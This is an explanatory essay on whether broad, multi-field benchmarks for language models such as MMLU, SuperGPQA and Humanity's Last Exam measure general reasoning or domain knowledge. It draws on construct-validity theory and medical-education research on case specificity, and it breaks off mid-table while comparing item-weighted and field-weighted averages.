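# Domain breadth in reasoning benchmarks for language models: general reasoning or domain knowledge?

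## Benchmarks that span professional fields, and what they are said to measure

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking each answer. The overall score is usually the share of items that a model answered correctly. Many benchmarks take their items from a wide range of subjects and professions, and their builders label each item with a domain, or field, such as law, medicine or civil engineering. Papers report the overall score, often with a score for each field, and many describe the overall score as a measure of reasoning.

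That description is hard to check, because answering a professional question usually takes both domain knowledge and reasoning. Domain knowledge is the facts, rules, formulas and conventions of a field that a question requires but does not state. Reasoning is the steps that lead from the stated and recalled information to an answer. The mix matters to anyone who wants to use a model on work outside the benchmark, because reasoning skill may carry over to a new field, while a good memory for tort law will not.

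A law question in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark MMLU, requires both domain knowledge and reasoning. A salesman ignores a sign warning off trespassers and drives up to a house, where an explosive charge under the driveway injures him. The question is whether he can recover damages. To answer it, a model needs to know the common-law rule that an owner may not use deadly force merely to keep people off land. It must then work out that the rule still protects a man who read the warning and drove on.

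In a medical item from the same paper, a patient has low blood calcium after a thyroid operation in which the surgeons tied off several vessels, and the model must pick the damaged vessel. The answer depends on two anatomical facts, that the parathyroid glands control calcium and that their main artery branches off the thyrocervical trunk. The reasoning goes back from the low calcium to the glands and then to the artery, which takes only a few steps for anyone who knows the anatomy.

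For an engineering example, suppose a 6-metre beam is supported at each end, carries a 10-kilonewton load at its middle, and can take a bending moment of up to 12 kilonewton-metres. The knowledge needed to work out whether it will hold is the formula for the largest moment, load times length divided by four. The reasoning is to put in the numbers, get 15 kilonewton-metres, and conclude that the beam fails because 15 is more than 12.

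Researchers don't distinguish sharply between knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) classes a benchmark as knowledge-centric when most of its items mainly call for retrieving or verifying a fact, and as reasoning-centric when most call for operations such as inference, calculation or comparison. It adds that many benchmarks need both. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, say that benchmarks built around a field of human activity test a mixture of reasoning, domain understanding and domain knowledge.

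An item's domain label doesn't show how much the item tests reasoning and how much it tests domain knowledge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an MMLU item from "Logical Fallacies", a subject whose name suggests reasoning. The item largely tests whether the model remembers the definition of a fallacy with a Latin name.

### One wrong answer, two causes

US federal tax law lets a single person exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on the sale of a main home from taxable income if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. A test item based on this rule might describe a single woman who buys a house for $400,000 on 1 March 2019 and moves in that day. She moves out on 1 June 2022, leaves the house empty, and sells it for $700,000 on 1 March 2025. The question is how much of the profit is taxable.

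The profit is $300,000. The five-year window opens on 1 March 2020, and she lived in the house for 27 months of it, three more than she needed. She can exclude $250,000, so $50,000 is taxable.

A model that has not learned the exclusion will answer $300,000. So will a model that can recite the exclusion word for word but starts the window a year late, counts 15 months and concludes that she does not qualify. Both score zero, and their final answers are identical. Printing the rule above the question would help only the model that had not learned it.

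Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could correctly complete a prompt about the order of operations in arithmetic and then complete "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. In tax law, *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2020) introduced a test of applying written rules to the facts of a case, and the language models of the time did badly on it. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) still reported regular mistakes with statutes that people find easy to interpret. Models have since improved a good deal. According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), recent models come within 10% of the right figure on more than 90% of well-formed tax calculations.

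When a model has to write out its argument, missing knowledge can be easier to distinguish from poor reasoning. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law, many answers, mostly from models with openly released weights, follow the proper legal method but argue from the wrong legal norms. *TaxPraBen* (2026), on Chinese tax practice, scores recall, understanding and application of tax knowledge separately. Application scores were the lowest, though the models tested are now old. Few exams separate these abilities so clearly. The German university tax exams in *SteuerLLM* (2026) require doctrine, legal analysis and arithmetic in combination, and specialised training improved performance on them more than model size alone did.

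### From MMLU to professional work

MMLU set the pattern for broad benchmarks. Its 57 subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law, and students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models need "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability" to do well, and that they designed the test to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and they estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. By early 2025 the leading models had passed 90%. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) concluded from the answers of 1,000 models that the total score mainly reflects factual retrieval.

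The benchmarks that followed were harder, and their builders put more weight on reasoning. GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", covers only biology, physics and chemistry, and its questions are meant to be ones that a search engine can't settle. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts in the relevant field answered 65% of its 448 questions correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answered 34%, with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web. Searching the web for that long did not close the gap, which could reflect either the experts' knowledge of their field or their ability to reason about it.

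In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) called the original MMLU "mostly knowledge-driven" and set out to add "reasoning-focused questions". They merged the 57 subjects into 14, dropped easy items, added harder science problems and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72.6%. Although the benchmark was rebuilt to stress reasoning, missing expertise in the field accounted for 35% of the 120 GPT-4o errors they examined. Flawed reasoning accounted for 39% and computation errors for 12%.

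*SuperGPQA* (2025) is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 26,529 questions and a claim to test "graduate-level knowledge and reasoning capabilities across 285 disciplines". The best model at release, DeepSeek-R1, scored about 62%. The benchmark does not test knowledge and reasoning evenly across fields. By the paper's count, 55.4% of the engineering questions require calculation, compared with 3.3% in medicine and 0.5% in law. Scores in engineering and law are therefore probably not evidence of the same thing, although calculation is only one kind of reasoning and a law question can require plenty of thought without it.

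Humanity's Last Exam, also from early 2025, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly a thousand contributors. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) call it "a focused measure of technical knowledge and reasoning". The sample questions differ widely in how much they depend on each. In one, the model must say how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another fully defines a random process, and the model must work out for which classes of graphs it settles into a uniform distribution. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which made the exam hard but didn't show whether the models had lacked a fact or reasoned badly.

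Scores on this exam have risen fast. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% in the original paper. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5%, according to *All evaluations*, a page kept by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in GPQA, from its main index because models had saturated it, with scores already too high to rise much further. The company replaced it with tests of professional work, such as answering questions from long business documents, where the best model fully satisfied the graders on only 33.2% of tasks.

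The wider field shows the same trend. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Chao Wang, 2026) maps 14,767 papers posted between January 2022 and August 2026 that introduce or update a test for language models. The table compares the first eight months of 2024 with the same months of 2026. A paper can count towards several fields.

| Field | Papers, Jan–Aug 2024 | Papers, Jan–Aug 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
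| Healthcare and biomedicine | 174 | 736 | 4.2 times |
| Finance and business | 102 | 667 | 6.5 times |
| Engineering | 61 | 509 | 8.3 times |
| Law and public policy | 46 | 219 | 4.8 times |
| General or cross-domain | 792 | 2,237 | 2.8 times |
| All papers | 1,683 | 5,734 | 3.4 times |

All four professional fields grew faster than the total, while the general category grew more slowly but remained the largest. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the papers, and Wang checked by hand whether a sample of them belonged in the collection but not whether the field labels were right. Engineering also started from a small base, but an eightfold rise is too large to be explained by a few mislabelled papers.

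### Construct validity

The problem with the tax item is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and reasoning in a language model is similar. If a benchmark is a valid measure of reasoning, a model that scores higher does so because it reasons better, not because its training data contained more case law.

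For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 18.5% were meant to measure reasoning. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that what was being measured has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten papers therefore gave a widely agreed definition. In 53.4% of the papers, there was evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of the papers cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

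These percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers coded the same papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops at 2024, whereas about three quarters of the papers in Wang's collection date from 2025 and 2026. It is not yet known whether the newer ones do better.

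In 61.2% of the papers, the ability under test was made up of several smaller abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. If a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, they advise testing models on that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores, so that a model does not lose marks for reasoning when it lacked only a fact. For the house sale, that would mean first asking the model how much profit a single seller can exclude and on what conditions. If it cannot answer, its figure of $300,000 is not evidence about its reasoning.

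## Does averaging over many fields cancel out knowledge?

Testing a model separately on every fact behind every item takes a lot of work when a benchmark has thousands of items. Covering many fields seems like an easier way to keep knowledge from distorting the score. If law is one field out of twenty, a model with an unusually good memory for case law gains little overall, and it loses just as little from a gap in pharmacology. Over enough fields, such strengths and gaps should even out, so that the average reflects whatever helps in all of them. Reasoning is the obvious candidate, since lawyers, doctors and engineers all have to get from premises to a conclusion.

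*Xpertbench* (2026), which introduces 1,346 tasks from seven professional fields, argues that tests of a single discipline miss the "cross-domain synthesis and adaptable reasoning" that a versatile assistant needs. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers increasingly use the medical parts of general benchmarks such as MMLU to evaluate models' underlying reasoning. One advantage is that general benchmarks are less likely to overlap with the medical texts in a model's training data.

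Averaging over many fields dilutes the effect of knowledge that a model has in only one field, but it doesn't reduce the effect of differences in how much models know overall.

### The arithmetic of breadth

Suppose that each item requires one fact and then some reasoning. Let k be the share of these facts that a model knows, and r the chance that it reasons correctly once it has the fact. A correct answer takes both, so the chance of one is k × r. If r is the same in every field and only k varies, the average over n fields is:

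(r × k₁ + r × k₂ + … + r × kₙ) ÷ n = r × average k

Adding fields makes each k matter less, but the average k still affects the score no matter how many fields there are. The table shows invented numbers for three models.

| Model | r | k in medicine | k in each of three other fields | Score in medicine | Average over four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
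| C | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.665 | 0.48 |

Model A reasons best, but Model B scores higher because it knows more. If each model's k stays the same in every new field, B leads by two points whether the benchmark averages over four fields or four hundred.

Model C is a medical specialist. It beats both other models on a purely medical benchmark but comes last over four fields. With sixteen more fields in which its k is 0.6, its average would fall further, to 0.43. A broad benchmark shows that C's strength is limited to one field, which is useful to anyone choosing a general assistant. But B and C reason equally well, so the eight-point gap between them over four fields comes entirely from knowledge.

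We also can't recover r and k from the average score. A score of 0.54 could come from an r of 0.9 and a k of 0.6, the other way round, or about 0.73 for each. Since neither number can be above 1, the score only shows that both are at least 0.54. This minimum is much more informative for a very high score than for a middling one. A model that scores 0.95 must know at least 95% of the facts and reason correctly at least 95% of the time on items of that difficulty, provided that it did not see the answers in training.

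The ranking of A and B depends much more on what the items require than on how many fields they come from. If every item required two facts instead of one, the chance of knowing both would be k × k, and B would lead 0.45 to 0.32. If every item required one fact and two equally hard rounds of reasoning, A would lead 0.49 to 0.39. A benchmark builder who wants reasoning to count for more can therefore choose items with few facts and many steps, without adding any fields.

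Averaging over many fields would isolate reasoning if all the models compared had the same average k. Models differ in size and training data, so there is no reason to expect their averages to be equal.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out guessing, but that is easy to add. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses whenever it fails will get a quarter of the remaining items right. A then scores 0.655 and B 0.67, so the gap shrinks but B still scores higher. The formula also assumes that r is the same in every field. If a model reasons best in the fields it knows best, its average score will be higher than the product of its average r and average k. If r and k are both 0.9 in one field and both 0.5 in another, the average score is 0.53, while the product of the averages is 0.49.

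The assumption that k and r are independent is harder to deal with, because reasoning can sometimes replace a forgotten fact. For example, an engineer who has forgotten the formula for the largest bending moment in the previous section's beam can still work out the answer. Each support carries half of the 10-kilonewton load, and the middle of the beam is 3 metres from either support, so the moment there is 5 times 3, the same 15 kilonewton-metres. But nobody can work out the $250,000 tax exclusion on a house sale this way.

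Reasoning also helps language models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), models answered simple factual questions that need no step-by-step logic, yet turning on reasoning let them give correct answers that they effectively could not produce without it. According to the paper, this happens because generating more text gives the model extra computation, regardless of the content, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

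*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models can recall 10–20% of facts only by thinking first. The gains were largest for facts that are hard to recall. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, thinking improved recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Because the questions were too simple to need any deduction, the paper attributes the gains to thinking helping the models find facts they had mostly stored already. If thinking raised model A's k from 0.6 to 0.7, its score would go from 0.54 to 0.63 with no change in r, and an observer could easily mistake that for better reasoning.

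A model also does not have one fixed k. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examined four models on five sets of facts and found that the parameters a model relies on for a fact depend partly on the type of question. A model may therefore recall a fact in a fill-in-the-blank test but not in a multiple-choice one. This complicates the advice to test a model's knowledge directly and adjust the score, because a model that can recite the house-sale exclusion may still fail to retrieve it during a calculation.

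An answer may also go wrong at more than two stages. The questions in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) look simple but require a model to cover a complete set of facts and then reason over it. Missing knowledge alone did not explain the models' poor results, and the paper points to failures of completeness, awareness and application. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* likewise cites evidence that models sometimes have the facts for a task but rely on superficial cues. In the tax example, a model might be able to state the exclusion and count months but fail to recognize that the rule applies. It is unclear whether that failure should lower k or r.

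These complications make an average over many fields harder to interpret than it looks from the formula, but covering many fields still doesn't remove the effect of knowledge from the score.

### Doctors who solve one case and miss the next

Medical educators faced a similar problem with people half a century ago. They wanted to teach and test clinical reasoning, the thinking that takes a doctor from symptoms to a diagnosis, and many hoped it was a general skill. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts what they learned.

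In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students deal with simulated patients. At Michigan State the participants thought aloud, and at McMaster they watched a videotape afterwards and recalled their thoughts. Both research groups found that participants formed several possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathered evidence for or against each one. Students did this as much as experts did, but the experts started from better guesses.

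The Michigan State work described in *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) also showed that doctors' success varied widely from case to case. The correlation between success on one case and another was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.3 means that results on one case explain only 9% of the variation in results on another. Elstein named this pattern content specificity, and many researchers concluded that solving a case depends mostly on what the doctor knows about that illness. Others call it case specificity, a term that doesn't imply a cause.

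Doctors can reach different diagnoses on two cases that require the same knowledge. In *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) gave simulated cases to residents, who are doctors in specialist training, and to students in hospital placements. They varied the content of the cases systematically, and some pairs presented the same problem with a different actor as the patient. The residents' diagnoses were hardly more consistent across such a pair than chance, with an agreement of 0.12 on a scale where chance gives 0. Gaps in their knowledge of the illness can't explain this, because both cases involved the same illness.

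Chance may explain some of the low correlation between single cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a group of doctors have a 70% chance of solving a case and the other half a 50% chance, whatever the illness. Their ability is completely general, yet the correlation between success on one case and on another is only about 0.04, because chance has so much influence on a single result. Over 100 cases, the stronger doctors would average 70 correct diagnoses and the weaker ones 50, and the two groups would barely overlap. Low correlations between single cases are therefore weak evidence that there is no general skill or that knowledge decides everything.

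Exam data support the same conclusion. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Medical Council of Canada examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, with questions about each. About 80% of the error variance, the variation that does not reflect a student's overall level, arose between questions on the same case. If success depended on knowing the illness, a student who did well on one question about a patient should have done well on the others too. A defender of the knowledge explanation could fairly reply that diagnosing an illness and treating it require different facts, but this makes the relevant knowledge so specific that the explanation becomes hard to test.

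Two studies from 2008 looked directly for a general component by dividing the variance in students' marks into a part specific to particular content and a part that carries over between cases. *Content specificity* (Mattick, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) did this for two cohorts of second-year students at Peninsula Medical School in Britain. Content-specific skills accounted for 54% of the variance in one cohort and 43% in the other, while transferable skills accounted for 13% and 16%, respectively. Removing transferable skills from the statistical model made it fit the data less well.

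Wimmers and Fung (2008), in *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance*, found a larger share. They analysed the marks of 350 third-year students on five cases, with separate marks for history taking, physical examination and communication. Skills that carried over between cases accounted for half of the explained variance. But in the best-fitting model these skills were unrelated, so a student who took good histories in every case was no more likely to be good at examining patients. This is evidence for several general skills rather than a single one, and one of them, communicating well with patients, is not a reasoning skill.

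Norman advised counting students' successes on many short cases instead of scrutinising how they reason through one or two long ones. Broad benchmarks use the same approach. It works well for Norman's purpose, because luck and odd gaps in knowledge matter less over many cases, and the mark becomes a steadier estimate of how good a doctor is overall. That mark still partly reflects knowledge, which is fine for a licensing body but not for someone who wants to measure reasoning alone.

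### Do knowledge and reasoning come apart at all?

Norman went further and concluded, "There is no such thing as clinical reasoning". He meant that experts have no separate reasoning skill for an examiner to measure. They have many kinds of knowledge, including textbook mechanisms, lists of symptoms and memories of past patients, and they use whichever kind suits the problem.

One experiment in his review shows how much a single memory can affect a diagnosis. Residents studied example electrocardiograms, the traces that doctors use to check the heart. Half of the residents saw one trace of a heart attack with a description of a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it with a description of an 80-year-old woman. Later, they all saw the trace of a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem. Of the residents whose earlier example was a banker, 23% diagnosed the new trace correctly,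 compared with 46% of the others. A patient's job has no bearing on how to read the trace, so the difference must have come from the memory of one earlier patient.

Several other researchers in medical education share Norman's view. Gruppen (2017), in *Clinical Reasoning*, holds that knowledge is the key to performance, not any general process, and that courses in clinical reasoning work mainly because they also teach medicine. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, agree that the content of experts' reasoning sets them apart, and point out that performance is inconsistent even across cases within one specialty. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *Critical thinking, biases and dual processing*, call general thinking skills a "myth". *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes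 Christine McGuire complaining as early as 1985 that examiners were still chasing a "chimera" despite "a mind-numbing torrent of studies".

However, in another study Norman describes, medical students learned to diagnose skin conditions, and those who started from a first impression and then checked it systematically were about 10% more accurate. The students had all had the same training, so the change of method evidently helped. Norman replies that such methods are only ways of getting at specific knowledge, and that their effects in experiments are usually small. The experiment with two actors also counts against the view that knowledge explains nearly everything.

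Doctors acquire knowledge and practice together over many years, so it is hard to vary one while holding the other fixed. With a language model, a tester can easily change how much it has to know, for instance by putting the relevant facts above the question. If model A got 54% of items right without the facts and 90% with them, the formula would give it an r of 0.9 and a k of 0.6.

Researchers who want to test knowledge and reasoning separately rely on this kind of control. *SynthWorlds* (Gu and Bhat, 2025) uses matching tasks about the real world and an invented one, so that memorised facts help only with the real-world tasks. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) instead splits each step of a model's written reasoning into a fact and a logical operation. It then separately scores whether the fact is correct and how much the step reduces uncertainty about the final answer.

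The two scores can diverge. In the house-sale item, a model might write that a single seller can exclude $500,000, the limit for many married couples. That step is false, but it leads directly to the answer that none of the $300,000 profit is taxable. A remark that people also pay tax on profits from shares would be true but would not help answer the question.

Even supporters of separate tests accept that knowledge and reasoning work closely together. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* calls for evaluations that disentangle the two, but says its findings "do not imply a strict separation". *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese law, concludes that good legal reasoning takes both general reasoning ability and exact knowledge, down to the subparagraph of a statute and the version in force at the time. But abilities that depend on each other can still be measured separately. In the formula,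 a model with a k of zero gets nothing right however well it reasons, yet a tester can still estimate its r by giving it the facts. Only tests on models can show whether Norman's argument applies to them, which it would if r, measured this way, varied so much from field to field that no general figure described it.

### Validity for what?

Whether it matters that a score mixes knowledge and reasoning depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued that validity requires evidence for each conclusion people draw from a score, so the same test may support one conclusion and not another.

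Suppose a company wants a model to answer professional questions much like those in the benchmark, without any documents to consult. B is the better choice, by 0.56 to 0.54, and it doesn't matter to the company whether the two-point lead comes from knowledge or reasoning. Another company wants a model to apply its internal rules, which it will include with every request. Then k is 1 for both models, so A gets 90% right and B gets 70%, the reverse of the benchmark ranking.

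Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this account too thin on its own because it requires researchers to justify their conclusions but gives them little help in saying what reasoning is. Freiesleben also rejects a stricter account by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires that reasoning exist inside the model and cause the differences in scores. This is difficult to show for language models because researchers studying their inner workings have so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

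In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the account that Freiesleben defends. In it, a nomological network is a set of stated expectations about what a concept is and isn't related to. Freiesleben borrows a starting point for reasoning from research on human abilities. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several moves ahead. Someone who reasons well should usually have a good working memory, and reasoning should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

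A benchmark builder would write down these expectations first and then make a test for each task. Each test should have representative items and agree with independent tests of the same task. If people want to use a test to predict something, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, they need to check that its predictions are accurate. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, the builder would compute this score for many models and check whether it correlates with the other abilities as expected.

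Most broad benchmarks stop at the average, but Freiesleben writes that "aggregation alone does not secure construct validity". A builder who claims that an average over law, medicine and engineering measures reasoning should be able to predict which other scores it will correlate with. A reasonable prediction is that it will correlate more closely with scores on logic puzzles, which need few facts, than with scores on a plain recall test. If the best-scoring models were mostly like B, the average would probably correlate more closely with the recall scores.

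When a prediction fails, the benchmark may be a poor measure of reasoning, or the network may be wrong, which is a real possibility when the network comes from human psychology. Some studies suggest that language models can combine very high reasoning scores with very low working-memory scores, a pattern that the human theory does not predict. People also tend to associate good reasoning with broad knowledge, so a network for reasoning would have to allow for some correlation with a recall test and set a limit on it. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to check their tests in this way.

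## How to read a domain-distribution table

A paper that introduces a broad benchmark usually includes a table with the number or share of items in each field. This domain-distribution table is often the main evidence of breadth, and readers can learn a lot from it before they run any tests of their own. They should ask six questions, in this order:

1. What do the numbers count: items, tasks or marking criteria?
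2. Who assigned each item to a field, and can an item belong to more than one?
3. Where did the items come from, and which ones did the builders discard?
4. How much does each field count towards the headline score?
5. How uncertain is the score in each field?
6. Which fields are missing?

MMLU is a good benchmark to practise on, because its items are public and other researchers have checked many of them by hand.

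### What the numbers count

MMLU's test set, which models are scored on, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each worth one mark. *Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) lists how many belong to each of the 57 subjects. Professional law has 1,534 questions (10.9%), and moral scenarios, which asks whether people's actions are morally wrong, has 895 (6.4%). Professional accounting has 282 (2.0%) and professional medicine 272 (1.9%). Several subjects, such as college chemistry and business ethics, have exactly 100 (0.7%). An equal split would give each subject 1.75% of the questions, so professional law has about six times an equal share and college chemistry has less than half of one.

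Adding up the question counts can reveal errors in the table. *SuperGPQA* lists 314 economics questions in one table and 873 in another. Only 873 brings the column to the stated total of 26,529. The faulty table also has 314 in the next column, as the length of the longest economics question, so somebody probably copied the number across by mistake.

Large numbers can also come from counting something smaller than a task. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has 7,347 "response-criterion pairs" in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, but they come from only 80 tasks, 20 in each field. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked three models' answers against every criterion, which works out to about 31 criteria per task. A model that misunderstands a finance task may miss most of its criteria at once, so the 600 or so finance criteria are much weaker evidence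 than 600 separate questions would be. PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, has 8,316 pairs from only 20 tasks.

The same paper points out that a small benchmark can have very few tasks per domain. DeepResearch-Bench has 100 tasks across 22 domains, but half of the tasks are in Chinese, which leaves an average of 2.3 English tasks per domain.

### Who assigned the fields

Each MMLU item has a single subject label, so a field split across several labels can look smaller than it is. Medicine, for example, is split across six subjects (professional medicine, anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics and virology), which together have 1,111 items, or 7.9% of the test. Law has three subjects (professional law, international law and jurisprudence) with 1,763 items, or 12.6%.

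Broad groups can also be misleading. MMLU sorts its subjects into four groups. In the humanities group, professional law and moral scenarios make up 52% of the items, so a model's humanities score depends more on those two subjects than on the other eleven combined, which include history, philosophy and world religions.

In Humanity's Last Exam, the person who submits a question also names its subject. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 182 questions are labelled physics, or 228 if narrower labels such as biophysics and quantum physics are included. Both counts are reasonable measures of how much physics the exam contains, although the second is a quarter larger.

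Some items belong to more than one field. The house-sale question from the first section could count as law or accounting. A benchmark builder can pick one label, divide the item between the two fields, or count it in both, which makes the column add up to more than the number of items.

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide items in this way in *XDomainBench*. Each session in the benchmark is a series of linked questions that draw on one to four of 20 domains. For every question, they set target weights, such as 0.6 for chemistry and 0.4 for physics. A language model writes the question, and three models then estimate how much it relies on each domain. If the estimates are too far from the target, the question must be rewritten.

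Combining domains made the sessions harder. On questions with fixed answers, six large models, all since superseded, succeeded in 38.7% of sessions with one domain, 28.1% with two, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four. Nearly all of the drop came with the second domain. However, scores on a stricter measure based on the words of the expected answer kept falling as domains were added.

Missing knowledge could also produce this pattern, which Gong and colleagues call a "reasoning collapse". In the previous section's example, Model B's score fell from 0.56 to 0.45 when each item required two facts instead of one, with no change in its reasoning. The same would happen if the second fact came from another field. Gong and colleagues also compared the opening questions of mixed sessions with those of single-domain sessions and found a drop there too. This rules out errors carried over from earlier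 questions as the cause, but missing facts could still explain the drop.

They also chose mostly combinations of domains with similar questions, so the results give little evidence about less similar pairs. In an ordinary table with one label per item, good scores in medicine and in law don't guarantee a good score on questions about medical negligence.

### Where the items came from and which ones survived

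The size of an MMLU subject probably reflects how many practice questions students could find online. Many newer benchmarks also filter their items, often by discarding the ones that models already answer correctly. The number of items left in a field is then:

questions submitted × share that the models got wrong × share that reviewers accepted

Suppose that lawyers submit 1,000 questions and mathematicians submit 4,000. The models fail 40% of the law questions and 10% of the mathematics questions, and reviewers accept a quarter of the questions the models failed. The table will show 100 items in each field. The counts match only because the models' higher failure rate in law happens to offset the smaller number of law submissions, not because anyone balanced the fields. If better models failed only 5% of the mathematics questions, the same submissions would leave 50 mathematics items.

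Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to expert reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the exam. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for any accepted question. Academic credit probably matters more to a university researcher than to a practising accountant, and most of the contributors were professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers also shaped the mix deliberately by emphasising difficult mathematics, because they wanted to test reasoning that applies in many fields.

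This kind of filter also makes it harder to compare fields. Phan and colleagues say the models' low scores are "partially by design". A model that scores 5% in both law and mathematics on such an exam could still be much better at one of them in ordinary use.

Builders can shape a benchmark's mix of domains without meaning to. The *SuperGPQA* team collected a similar number of reference books for each of its 285 subfields, yet 77.2% of the final questions are in science, engineering or medicine. The paper attributes this to scientific and technical fields yielding more questions that met its standards for quality and difficulty. But those standards favored some fields over others, because the experts gave priority to worked textbook examples and to problems that need calculation or reasoning, which are easier to find in engineering than in history.

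### Answer keys that are wrong more often in some fields

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those and leaves 190. If the models' answers never match the wrong keys, all 50 faulty questions stay. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to 21%, and reviewers have to find them among questions that are difficult to check.

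Humanity's Last Exam contains errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its researchers reviewed closely had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by Skarlinski and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic check and revision of the exam, also lists incomplete reference answers and questions that lack the information needed to answer them.

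MMLU has errors too, and they are unevenly spread across subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 randomly chosen items in each of the 57 subjects. They found flaws in 57 of the 100 virology items, 18 in professional law, 6 in professional accounting and 1 in professional medicine. Weighting each subject by its size gives an estimated error rate of 6.49% for the whole test. Professional law is so large that its 18% error rate implies about 276 flawed items, roughly 30% of the estimated total.

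Removing the flawed items can change how models rank. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place on all the items to a tie for first on the sound ones. But only 43 of the 100 virology items the experts checked were sound, so a few answers could move a model several places.

The kind of flaw also matters. In 11 of the 18 flawed law items, more than one option was correct. The law and accounting items are also based on American rules, but they don't state this. A model that applied English law correctly could lose marks because the question didn't specify the country, and its law score would look like a failure of knowledge or reasoning.

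Gema and colleagues also noticed that in law and formal logic, models did about as well on the flawed items as on the sound ones, or better. They suggest the models may have memorised the published answers. That is plausible for items with a wrong answer key, but when two options are correct, a model can match the key without having seen it.

### How much each field counts

The headline score is usually the share of all items answered correctly. This is an item-weighted average, so fields with more items count for more. A field-weighted average is the mean of the fields' individual scores, so every field counts equally.

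The order of the models can depend on which average is used. The table uses the real sizes of three MMLU subjects, but the scores, in percent, are invented.

| Model | Law (1,534 items) | Accounting (282) | Medicine (272) | Item-weighted average | Field-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | 85 | 66.6 | 76.7 |
| B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 72.1 | 75.3 |

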